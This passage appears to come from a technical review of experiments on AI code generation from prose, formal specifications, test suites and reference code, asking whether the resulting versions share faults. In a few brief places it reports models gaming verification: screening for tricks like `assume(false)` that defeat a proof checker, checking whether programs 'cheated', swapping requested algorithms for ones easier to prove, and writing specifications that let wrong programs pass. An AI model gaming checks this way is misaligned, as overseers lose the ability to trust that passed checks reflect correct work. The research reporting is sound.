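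Two further studies suggest that a specification's content may matter more than its form. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write programs with ChatGPT. Filling in a structured template first reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. A longer template, which also asked for details such as forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules, reduced them by 47.2%. Haeri (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, studied tests written by models. Giving the model the specification as a list of rules made its tests much more effective, and the benefit came from the content of the rules, not their format. Eight test suites written without the rules were far less effective, even when combined.

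Neither study counted coincident failures, but both suggest a confound in any experiment that does. A formula or test suite usually settles details that the prose leaves open. If versions built from it fail on different inputs than versions built from the prose, the extra information may be the cause, and adding that information to the prose might help more than mixing the forms.

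## Experiments on formal specifications, tests and reference models as inputs

Most experiments that change a code generator's input count how many of the resulting programs are correct. Few measure whether programs written from a formula, a test suite or an existing program contain different faults from programs written from prose, which anyone who wants to combine versions needs to know. Several do classify the failures, and so give at least a partial answer. Most of the evidence concerns formal specifications, because a computer can check a program against such a specification for every possible input.

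### Generation with a proof checker

A proof checker, or verifier, tries to establish mathematically that a program meets its formal specification. Most recent experiments use Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), Verus (which checks programs written in Rust) or Lean (a proof assistant that mathematicians also use). In Dafny and Verus, a specification has two parts. The *precondition*, marked "requires", describes the inputs the program has to handle. The *postcondition*, marked "ensures", describes what must be true of the output. For the relief valve, the two might look like this:

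```
requires  every reading is a valid number
ensures   valve_open  <==>  there are at least three readings
                            and the last three are all above 80
```

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for generating verified code from such a specification. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model receives a file with the specification and gaps for the code and the proof.
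2. It fills the gaps. In Dafny and Verus, the proof consists largely of hints such as loop invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program goes round a loop.
3. A script looks for tricks that would get around the checker. For example, the line `assume(false)` makes the checker accept a contradiction, from which anything follows.
4. The checker tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that the precondition allows.
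5. If the script or the checker finds a problem, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It usually has five attempts in total.

Suppose a model writes a program that counts consecutive high readings in an eight-bit counter, which rolls over to zero at the 256th. A test would need 256 high readings in a row to expose this fault. Verus would reject the program without running it, because it cannot prove that adding one always gives a number that fits in eight bits. The model might then cap the counter at three, and the proof would succeed.

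When this procedure fails, it usually produces no program. A low success rate therefore means that a project may not get a version from its formal specification. The rate is weak evidence of how often an accepted version would fail in service.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models from 2025. The best one solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. If a task counts as solved when at least one of the nine models solved it, the rates rise to 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

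The three sets of tasks were different, so Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, wrote equivalent specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The success rates still differed widely, which means that the languages and their tools account for much of the gap. Dafny finds many proofs automatically, Verus makes the model handle details of memory, and in Lean the model must construct the proof itself.

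Tools and time make a large difference. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set 161 problems in Lean. For each, a model must write a specification equivalent to a hidden reference specification, and then a program that provably satisfies the reference. The best systems they evaluated solved one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same problems to coding agents with access to Lean's tools, and the best agent solved 59. Most of the remaining difficulty came from mistakes in the reference specifications. Where the reference was sound, the best agent wrote a provably correct program for 92.3% of the problems.

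Two other benchmarks are harder. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems and gave each model one attempt without tools. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and verify whole code repositories.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Code and proof for mostly short functions | 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean |
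| Zhao and colleagues | Code and proof for textbook algorithms | 42.9% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus, 14.3% in Lean |
| Sosso and colleagues | Code and proof for short functions with sound specifications | 92.3% in Lean |
| Xie and colleagues | Proof only, for contest problems with finished code | 13.8% in Verus |
| Ye and colleagues | Code and proof for a whole repository | 27 of 43 repositories in Lean |

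The 13.8% is for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. On a sample of 200 problems, it reached 48.5% when it could repair its proof up to ten times. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so current rates are probably higher.

### Formal specifications compared with prose

*VeriContest* includes the most useful comparison of inputs. Ten models wrote ordinary Rust programs, without proofs, from the prose description of each problem, from its formal specification, or from both. Xie and colleagues then ran the programs on an average of about 246 tests per problem. These are the success rates of the four models that did best with prose:

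| Model | Prose | Formal specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.6% | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 82.0% | 83.8% |

All ten models did best with prose alone and worst with the formal specification alone.

With prose, several models failed mainly by producing wrong outputs, whereas with the formal specification nearly every model failed mainly by writing programs that did not compile. A common reason was that the model copied specification-only Verus number types into the executable code. Nobody would put a program that does not compile into service, so much of the drop in success is irrelevant to coincident failures.

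When Claude Opus 4.7 had both the prose and the formal specification, it failed on 195 problems. The published percentages imply that about 85 of those programs gave a wrong output and about 42 were too slow. With the prose alone, the same model failed on only 46 problems in total. Adding the formal specification therefore produced at least about 39 more programs with wrong outputs.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the slow programs came from models translating the logic literally. If a specification states that a condition holds *for all* pairs of items, for example, the model might write a loop that tries every pair. Such wording is the kind of hint about method that Avizienis wanted to keep out of specifications. Several generators given the same formula could all write the same slow search and time out on the same large inputs. Generators working from prose almost never timed out in this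 experiment, so in this respect the form of the specification did change which faults occurred.

The advantage of prose may be smaller for a new requirement. The contest problems are public, so a model may have seen the descriptions together with their solutions during training, but the formal specifications were new.

Success rates also do not show how much the failures overlap. GPT-5.5 failed on 25 problems with prose and on 227 with the formal specification. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, about six problems would be in both. The published rates are consistent with any overlap from none to all 25. Even when the model failed on a problem with both forms, the two programs might fail on different inputs.

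Bursuc and colleagues tested whether prose helps when a proof checker is involved. They took tasks from the benchmark *VERINA* (2025), which tests models on writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean, and translated the tasks into Dafny and Verus. Adding prose descriptions did not significantly improve results. GPT-5's success rate in Dafny fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, and the share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6%. In Verus, that share fell from 46.8% to 37.8%.

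This differs from *VeriContest*, where adding prose to a formal specification helped every model. A likely reason is that the prose had helped largely by preventing mistakes with notation, and the checker's error messages let the models correct these themselves. The main difficulty was then finding the proof, and an English description helps little with that.

### What a proof leaves open

If the checker and compiler work correctly, a proof rules out every departure from the specification, but the specification itself may still be too weak, place no constraint on the result, or require the wrong thing.

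A weak specification allows wrong outputs as well as right ones. Suppose that the translator of the valve requirement writes a one-way arrow instead of a two-way one:

$\text{open}_t \Rightarrow (p_t > 80) \land (p_{t-1} > 80) \land (p_{t-2} > 80)$

The specification now allows the valve to open only after three high readings, but it never requires the valve to open. A controller that keeps the valve shut forever meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept it.

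*VeriContest* originally contained the same mistake. One problem asks for a way to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices, or for an empty answer if there is none. The specification required a solution to exist whenever the program returned one, but did not require the program to return one whenever a solution existed, so an empty answer was always acceptable. Reviewers found the error and made the condition apply in both directions. In all, Xie and colleagues had to correct 132 of their 1,006 specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports similar errors outside benchmarks, where a tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which allowed an incorrect implementation to pass verification.

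Models can write very weak specifications when they must write both the specification and the program. In one *VeriContest* problem, the program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, but its postcondition required only that the program return two values. In a subtler example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers share no factor greater than 1. Its specification required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In another *Verus-SpecGym* problem, models from OpenAI and Google left out the same essential condition, so using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared omissions.

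Some formal specifications don't constrain the program's result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that generates Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of short tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some useful properties of these programs, such as termination, but nothing general about their answers. The system's prompt had put the requirement into example tests, so the tests were in effect the specification. Dafny assumes these tests hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

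Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts a component only if at least one of its postconditions refers to a definition in a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 on another. Weak specifications could be the cause, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests on the second benchmark, only 535 also had specifications that passed every check. A model can evidently write a correct program from the prose description while proving something weaker.

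Other researchers now check for this directly. The system in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) rejects specifications that cover only properties such as memory safety or output range. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) scores both how much of the requirement a specification covers and whether the verifier accepts the program.

A wrong specification is worse than a weak one because it excludes correct programs. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases, the specification had "P and Q" where its writer meant "if P, then Q". For the valve, this mistake would turn "if the last three readings are high, the valve is open" into "the last three readings are high and the valve is open". No controller can satisfy the second version, because a controller cannot make the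 pressure high.

Trying to write a verified program exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For 34 of the flawed specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. Comparing the reference with a separately written specification exposed most of the errors. This supports Avizienis's expectation that several specifications would act as a check on one another before anyone writes a program.

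### How proof checking affects shared faults

If a specification is too weak, each generator may still produce a correct program, and the versions can disagree. But if the specification requires a wrong output for some input, the checker rejects every program that handles that input correctly, and its error messages push each generator towards the same fault.

The difficulty function makes this precise. Consider an ideal checker and a specification that fixes the output for every input. A proof-checked version then fails wherever the specification is wrong and nowhere else, so $t_A(x)$ is always either 0 or 1. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, which gives:

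$E[t_A^2] = E[t_A]$

Two proof-checked versions fail together exactly as often as one fails alone, so the second version is useless against faults in the program's logic.

Pairing a proof-checked version with one written from prose could make shared failures much rarer. Suppose the formula is wrong on 0.1% of inputs because of a translation error, and prose versions fail on 0.4% of inputs for unrelated reasons. The two versions then fail together with probability $0.001 \times 0.004$, or four in a million, compared with one in a thousand for two proof-checked versions. If the error was already in the upstream requirement, the prose version is wrong on the same inputs, and the probability returns to about one in a thousand.

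This suggests using one proof-checked version and deriving the others from something else, although the figures are only an illustration.

Proof checking also affects how models design programs. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a reference algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. In these cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to verify the original algorithms. The new programs were correct but less efficient. Zhao and colleagues found similar simplifications, including a data structure without the step that makes it fast. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's programs passed the verifier, but only 40.3% also passed a review by another model, which checked that they used the requested algorithm and had not cheated.

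Generators whose designs must pass the same checker may therefore produce similar, simple designs. These would differ from what the same models usually write from prose, which could help a mixed group. But unless the specification limits time and memory, simple designs that are too slow or use too much memory are likely to fail together on large inputs.

### Test suites

Many programs can pass the same finite set of tests, and for the relief valve we can count them. If the valve's position depends only on whether each of the last three readings is above 80 bar (H) or not (L), there are eight possible patterns, from LLL to HHH. The four tests given earlier require the valve to stay shut for LLL, HHL and LHH, and to open for HHH. Each of the other four patterns could either open the valve or keep it shut, so $2^4 = 16$ different rules pass every test.

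A generator given only the tests will almost certainly choose "open after three high readings in a row", because it is the simplest and most familiar of the sixteen rules. Other generators will too, especially if they learned from similar code. This helps when the familiar rule is right. But suppose the sensor sometimes gives a single false low reading, so the engineers also want the valve to open on HLH. None of the tests contains this pattern, so every generator would probably make the same wrong choice. Adding a test for HLH would help, but asking for more versions would not.

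When a design has more inputs, the tests specify the correct output for a far smaller share of the cases. A program could even store the test inputs and their required outputs in a table and do anything on other inputs. Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from their models because a model can easily write code that passes every test it has been given.

Programs can pass the tests and still be wrong, even when nobody designed them to exploit the tests. In Vempaty and colleagues' reproduction of the earlier system, 1,519 of 1,640 programs passed the original tests for the short tasks, but only 1,270 passed a larger set. At least 249 programs, about a sixth of those that passed the original tests, were therefore wrong on some input those tests left out.

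These programs did not come from tests alone, so the figures show how much a test suite fails to exclude. They do not show how generators behave when they have nothing else to work from. Sosso and colleagues' experiment is somewhat closer to a comparison of inputs, although its agents were writing specifications. The agents first worked from prose alone. They then received example uses and test cases as well, together with written guidelines on matters such as edge cases:

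| Agent | Valid specifications, prose alone | Valid, with tests and guidelines | Matching the reference, prose alone | Matching, with tests and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 157 | 59 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 | 140 | 49 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 | 123 | 34 | 42 |

A specification counts as valid here if it is a reasonable reading of the prose. The added tests and guidelines made all three agents slightly more likely to find a reasonable reading, but did not reliably lead them to the one used in the reference, partly because many references were faulty. The agents received the tests and guidelines together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

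Tests can also contradict the written requirement. If generators follow the tests, one wrong expected output puts the same fault into every version that uses the suite. Sosso and colleagues allowed their agents to report a problem instead of producing an answer. In the coding stage, Claude made only a few such reports, which identified mistakes in the test cases that the researchers then corrected. A project could give its generators the same option with little extra work. The experiment was not designed to measure how often a model follows a wrong test without reporting it.

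### Reference models

A generator given a reference model translates an existing program into another language or rewrites it in the same one. Because the reference defines correct behaviour, its faults become part of the requirement. If the valve's reference code mistakenly sets the threshold at 800 bar instead of 80, a generator that changes it to 80 violates the requirement.

*Galápagos* enforces this definition strictly. Its developers chose 30 short functions, of 2 to 34 lines, from six open-source projects in areas such as cryptography and audio. For each function, GPT-4o wrote ten variants in C, the original language, and ten in Go. Each variant had to compile, both alone and within its project, and pass the tests. Finally, an equivalence checker tried to prove that the variant gives the same result as the original for every input.

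| Variants remaining after each step | C to C | C to Go |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300 | 300 |
| Compiled alone | 298 | 278 |
| Compiled within the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the tests | 248 | 207 |
| Proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |

Of the 455 variants that passed the tests, the checker confirmed only 37% as equivalent. Some of the others may also be equivalent, because the checker rejects any variant it lacks the time or memory to finish checking. Others contain real mistakes. For the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936, one variant returned about 7 billion instead of about 13 trillion, a fault that random testing could easily miss.

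In another variant, which the tests did catch, the model had rearranged a formula for the size of an audio frame. The original code divides by eight, drops the remainder and then multiplies by the number of channels. The variant multiplied before dividing, which can give a different result because the remainder is dropped later. Rewriting can therefore introduce new faults, but the study does not report whether separate variants tended to share them.

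The equivalence check has the same effect on shared faults as a proof checker with a wrong specification, because the accepted variants always fail together if the original function is wrong. The variants can still protect against faulty compilers, since a compiler bug that affects one variant may not affect another. The combined program runs every variant and stops unless they all agree.

Compiler optimisation removes some of the diversity. After the strongest optimisation, 72 of the 97 equivalent C variants still produced distinct machine code, but only 21 of the 73 Go variants did. Asking for a different programming language thus produced less diversity in the finished program than asking for a different way of writing the function in C.

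A reference model can also help find mistakes in another form of specification. While building *Vero*, Ye and colleagues let agents submit machine-checked proofs that the reference program violated its formal specification, that no program could satisfy a specification, or that specifications contradicted one another. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

This check can catch errors only where the reference and the specification differ. For most of the repositories, the researchers made the reference by translating Python code and derived the specifications from that code's documentation and tests. A misunderstanding in the original project could therefore appear in both. Showing a generator the code alongside another specification carries a similar risk, as in Rovai's satellite example.

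### Inputs for circuit design

The same four forms exist for digital circuits, but the differences between them are smaller. The output of a circuit without memory depends only on its present inputs, so an engineer can list every case in a truth table. A circuit with *n* binary inputs needs $2^n$ rows. The relief valve's circuit needs only eight if it receives the last three readings as high or low signals. The table is then both a complete test suite and a formal specification, which leaves the generator no unspecified cases to fill in. Truth tables soon become impractical for larger circuits, since one for adding two 32-bit numbers would have $2^{64}$ rows.

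A circuit with memory needs something more, such as a state diagram, which shows how the circuit moves from one state to another. The diagram fully specifies these moves only if every state has an arrow for every possible input. If an arrow is missing, different generators may fill the gap differently.

A reference model in C or Python usually gives the values that the circuit must compute, but not the clock cycle on which each one must appear. It may also not specify how many bits to use. In Python, a counter of high readings can grow without limit, but a circuit stores it in a fixed number of bits. Translating the model into a circuit could therefore introduce the rollover fault, which the Python program does not have.

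Small circuits could be good for testing the four-form proposal. Bishop objected that nobody could show different specifications to be equivalent. For a small circuit without memory, a computer can check that a truth table, a formula and a reference model agree on every input, so people need to judge only whether the prose matches them. Researchers could then generate many circuits from each form, knowing that any difference in failures did not come from a mismatch among those three specifications.

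### The four forms compared

The table separates formal specifications with a proof checker from those without one because the resulting faults are so different. The last column rates the evidence about which faults occur. None of this evidence comes from counting how often versions generated from different forms of specification fail together, so a form with a higher success rate is not necessarily a better one to combine with another form.

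| Form | Faults it tends to remove | Faults it tends to introduce | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Mistakes with formal notation, and needlessly slow methods | Wrong guesses where the text is unclear | Fairly strong for contest problems, though models may remember them |
| Formal specification without a proof checker | Misreadings of details that the prose leaves open | Code that does not compile, and slow searches copied from the logic | Fairly strong for the faults introduced, with ten models and 1,006 problems; weak for those removed |
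| Formal specification with a proof checker | Every departure from the specification | Any wrong output that the specification requires, in every accepted version; slower algorithms | Strong for the faults removed; moderate for the rest |
| Test suite | Misreadings that a test happens to cover | The same wrong rule in the cases between tests | Weak, and mostly indirect |
| Reference model | Wrong guesses about behaviour that the code already settles | The reference's own faults, and slips on rare inputs | Moderate, from one study of 30 short functions |

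## Experiments on ambiguous, incomplete and wrong requirements

Most of the experiments so far used clear, correct requirements, so they measured how often generators implement a good requirement badly. A wrong number in a requirement reaches every version, but the effect of an ambiguous phrase or a missing case is less predictable.

### Three defects in the valve requirement

The requirement for the relief valve reads "Open the relief valve when pressure exceeds 80 bar for three readings." Suppose this time that the vessel is safe only up to 70 bar. Suppose also that the customer wants the valve to open after three high readings in a row, and to open if the pressure sensor fails. The sentence then has a wrong value, an ambiguity and an omission:

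| Defect | Prose | Formula | Tests | Reference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bar instead of 70 | 80 | 80 | Inputs just above and below 80 | 80 |
| In a row, or in total? | Left to the generator | The translator chooses | Open, unless a test separates the two | The translator chooses |
| Failed sensor | Left to the generator | Not covered | Not covered | Invalid readings count as low, by accident |

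All four forms contain the wrong value of 80 bar, so every version keeps the valve shut at a steady 75 bar. A better translator would only make it more certain that each form contains this error.

"Three readings" could mean three in a row or three in total since the controller started. Given only the prose, the generator has to choose. Whoever writes the formula also has to choose, because the terms $p_t$, $p_{t-1}$ and $p_{t-2}$ refer to consecutive readings, whereas a total would need a sum. The reference code would count the total if it lacked the one line that resets the count to zero after a low reading. A reader of the finished formula or code cannot tell whether the choice came from the customer or was a guess.

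Tests can leave the ambiguity unresolved. The sequences (79, 79, 79), (81, 82, 83) and (81, 82, 80) each have the same outcome under both interpretations. Distinguishing them takes a sequence such as (81, 79, 82, 83), where the valve stays shut if the readings must be consecutive and opens if only the total matters. But an author will probably write this test only after noticing the ambiguity, and could then ask the customer about it.

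For the omission, suppose a failed sensor returns an invalid number, which the formula does not cover. If the translator adds the precondition that every reading is a valid number, a proof-checked version may do anything when the sensor fails. The reference code treats an invalid reading as low. A generator working from prose might do the same, skip the reading, or open the valve as a precaution.

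After the readings 81, 82, invalid, 83, a version that treats the invalid reading as low keeps the valve shut, while one that skips it opens the valve, so comparing the two reveals the omission. But if the sensor fails permanently while the pressure is low, both versions wrongly keep the valve shut forever, and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

### Do generators notice?

Researchers usually create a defective requirement by altering a good one, because they then know what it originally meant and have tests for it. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) manually made the descriptions in a standard set of short programming tasks ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete to see whether models would ask questions. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) measured the effect of such defects on the code and found that success rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Incomplete descriptions mostly led to structural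 errors, and ambiguous ones to programs that computed something other than what was intended. Contradictory descriptions led to programs with inconsistent logic.

For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems. At each turn, a model could ask one question or submit its program. Finding every missing detail would have taken an average of 1.65 questions per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were irrelevant. When one detail was missing, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. When two were missing, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

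Models asked about some kinds of missing detail much more often than others. Of the five models tested without extended reasoning, three asked about missing units two thirds of the time, but none of the five asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break a tie, more than 12.5% of the time. Three of the five never asked about the order of events. The ambiguity in the valve example, "in a row or in total", is probably closer to a missing comparison rule or order of events than to a missing unit.

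GPT-5 wrote correct programs for 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the damaged ones, although it could have asked for everything it needed. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models still failed to ask about most of the missing details in the same problems. GPT-5.5 asked about only 15% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 32%. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask, 59% were about a detail that was missing.

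*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports much better results from eleven coding agents. GPT5-Coder's first reply covered 87% of the goals that the researchers had hidden or blurred, and 66% of the missing technical conditions. Over a longer scripted conversation, it recovered 95% of those conditions. The results are probably better because *ClarEval* evaluates the questions themselves and sometimes removes the whole purpose of a task, an omission that is hard to overlook. Models seem able to ask good questions when the experimenter wants them, but they seldom ask when they could write a program instead.

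Asking a model whether a requirement is ambiguous gives unreliable answers. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks, then asked several models whether each original and rewritten text was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the ambiguous requirements, but only about half of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. If the test had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts, a model that called every text ambiguous would do about as well.

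### When every program takes the same wrong reading

An ambiguity is easiest to find when programs written from the same requirement implement different interpretations of it, but often they all implement the same one. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, describe a task to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or deleting only the extra copies. An example in the task showed that the first interpretation was correct, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote deleted only the extra copies.

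*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses almost the same ambiguity. When asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model returns 1, 2, 3, 4, though the user may have wanted 1, 3, 4. Models hardly ever choose the second meaning because the first is so much more familiar. In a second case from Jia and colleagues, the requirement gave a pyramid's height without stating whether it was measured vertically or along the slope, and again every program misread it in the same way.

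Yang and colleagues measured agreement on a larger scale. Each model wrote five programs per requirement, and the researchers counted how many pairs of programs had different results on at least one test. These are the rates for 164 short tasks and their ambiguous variants:

| Programs compared | Clear requirement | Ambiguous requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Both by DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Both by GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
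| Both by Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| Drawn from five models | 30.6% | 36.5% |

Ambiguity makes disagreement more common, but most pairs had the same test results even when the requirement was ambiguous. Some of these pairs may have failed the same test with different wrong outputs, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

Disagreement is also common when the requirement is clear, because one of the programs may contain a coding mistake. If half of a project's requirements were ambiguous, these rates imply that a disagreement between two GPT-4 programs would come from an ambiguous requirement about two thirds of the time. For programs drawn from all five models, the figure is 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. These models date from 2023 and 2024. As coding mistakes become rarer, a disagreement should become better evidence that something is wrong with the requirement.

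### Repairing the requirement

Jia and colleagues also built a tool, SpecFix, that rewrites ambiguous requirements without human help. It works as follows:

1. A model writes 20 programs from the requirement.
2. The tool runs them on the same inputs and groups those that behave alike.
3. It checks each group against the examples in the requirement. If any groups pass all the examples, it selects the largest of them. If none does, a model repairs one of the programs until it passes.
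4. A model then makes a small change to the text that favours the selected behaviour over the rejected ones.

For the network task, the tool added that only connections appearing exactly once should remain, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct programs. Across two sets of tasks and three models, SpecFix changed about 24% of the requirements and raised the success rate on those by about a third, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points over all the tasks. The repaired text usually helped other models too, by 9.6% on average, which suggests that the tool was often correcting real defects in the text and not just compensating for one model's habits.

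SpecFix aims to make the programs agree with each other and with the examples. Jia and colleagues tested these aims separately with GPT-4o. Agreement among the programs alone improved the success rate by 0.9%, agreement with the examples alone improved it by 4.2%, and pursuing both improved it by 6.8%. The examples are in effect a small test suite, so this is some of the best evidence that a second form of specification can expose a misreading of the first. In the network task, running any one of the 20 programs written from the same text on the example revealed a mistake that comparing the programs with each other could not.

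However, someone who knows the intended meaning has to supply the test, and the project has to run it. DeepSeek-V3 had been given the example when it wrote each of the 20 wrong programs. Giving one generator both the prose and the tests therefore does not replace running the tests.

Repairing an ambiguous requirement can also make it wrong. One task asked for a program to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". About 90% of DeepSeek-V3's programs wrongly swapped the case of only the consonants. If the requirement had contained no example, SpecFix would have selected this majority and rewritten the text to match. The programs would then have agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

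People can supply the missing details instead. The longer template in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment asked for such details, and it also reduced the number of distinct ways programs failed by about a fifth. Without these details, participants overestimated the share of generated code that was correct by about 23 percentage points. People are unlikely to look for a defect in a requirement when they believe the program works.

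### When a model performs the translation

A model that turns prose into a formula can introduce mistakes that no other form of the specification contains. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives an example in Rocq, a proof assistant. The task was to return the longest string in a list, or the first such string if there was a tie. The model's specification required every position of the returned string to come no later than any position of a string of the same length. In the list "a", "a", the string "a" is at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 to be no greater than 0, which no program can satisfy. The specification compiles and captures the intent of the task, but it doesn't account for duplicates.

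A mistake like this stays in one form, so another form can expose it. A translator that copies from another document is more dangerous, because the copy will repeat the original's mistakes and comparing the two won't reveal them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* measured how often this happens. Three models received the prose requirement for a contest problem and a C program that someone had written for it, but weren't told that the program was wrong. They had to write a formal specification that a verifier could use to check the program. A faithful specification would have made the verification fail.

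Only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs received a well-formed specification that the researchers classed as faithful. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. The researchers classed 74 of these as too weak and 111 as misled, meaning they described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, wrote fewer weak specifications but still sometimes copied the program's mistake. Of its 33 specifications that let a wrong program pass, 27 were misled.

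A specification copied from the program looks successful when the program is correct. One task defined a growing diamond of cells step by step. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, which returned $2n(n-1)+1$, it wrote a specification that required the result to equal that formula, and the verifier accepted this at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition that was closer to the text, but the verifier could not complete the proof. Ranking specifications by how easily a program passes them would favour the one copied from the program.

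Incorrect code also affects the tests that models write. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that incorrect code is more likely to pass a model's tests if the model saw that code when writing them. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined models that write both the code and the tests, as coding agents now commonly do. They had five models write ten programs for each task, kept the programs whose wrong outputs were not too easy to detect, and then asked for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description before any code existed. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

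Even at the better figure, tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues chose the hardest fault for each task, so such tests would catch a larger share of ordinary faults. Hiding the code from the test writer removes only one source of shared mistakes, because a model may overlook the same case when it writes the code and when it writes the tests.

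### One translator or several

If a model produces the formula, the tests and the reference code in a single conversation, its earlier answers are part of the input for the later ones. The experiments above suggest that it will then tend to repeat its first interpretation. At a minimum, a project can make each translation in a separate run whose only input is the upstream requirement.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the value of this separation when translating in the opposite direction, from formal specifications back into English, to check the specifications. When the translating model could also see the original requirement, the share of faulty specifications caught was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower. A model that has just read "sort a list" tends to report that the formula requires sorting even when it doesn't.

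Separate runs prevent this kind of copying, but they don't remove a preference that every run of the model shares. DeepSeek-V3 made the same choice in all 20 of its programs for the network task, even though they were sampled separately. Using different models or people would be a better safeguard, as long as they don't share the preference.

An advantage of using a single translator is that the four forms are more likely to mean the same thing. If two versions then disagree, the cause is probably a coding fault, and engineers don't have to work out which interpretation the customer wanted. With separate translators, the cause may be either a coding fault or a difference in how the translators interpreted the requirements.

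A project could get most of both benefits by working in two stages. First, separate translators would write the four specifications, and engineers would compare them and ask the customer to resolve every difference. Only then would the generators start. A wrong answer from the customer would still affect every version.

### Using disagreement to find ambiguity

Back-to-back testing is the simplest way to detect different interpretations of a requirement, and it did so in the PODS reactor experiment. Its success depends on the inputs. For example, given a sequence of four valve readings, one version might count high readings in a row while another counts the total. The two versions then leave the valve in different positions only on HHLH, HLHH and HHHL (H is high, L is low). If high and low readings are equally likely, 3 sequences in 16 expose the ambiguity. If engineers use readings typical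 of normal operation, and one in a hundred is high, only about 3 sequences in a million expose it.

Generating more programs makes it more likely that both interpretations appear. If a model takes the less common interpretation 10% of the time, as with the letters and vowels, a set of four programs includes both about 34% of the time and a set of twenty about 88%. Since AI versions are cheap to generate, a project could produce twenty from each form of specification to look for disagreements during development, even if it planned to install only four.

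*ClarifyGPT* (2023) automated this. A model writes several programs from one requirement, and the system runs them on test inputs. If all the outputs match, the system treats the requirement as clear. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs, shows the model one from each group, and has it write a question about the difference. In *CONTRA*, this method found 29% of the missing details with GPT-5.5, almost twice as many as the model found by itself. But only 20% of its questions were about missing details, because coding mistakes also make the outputs differ.

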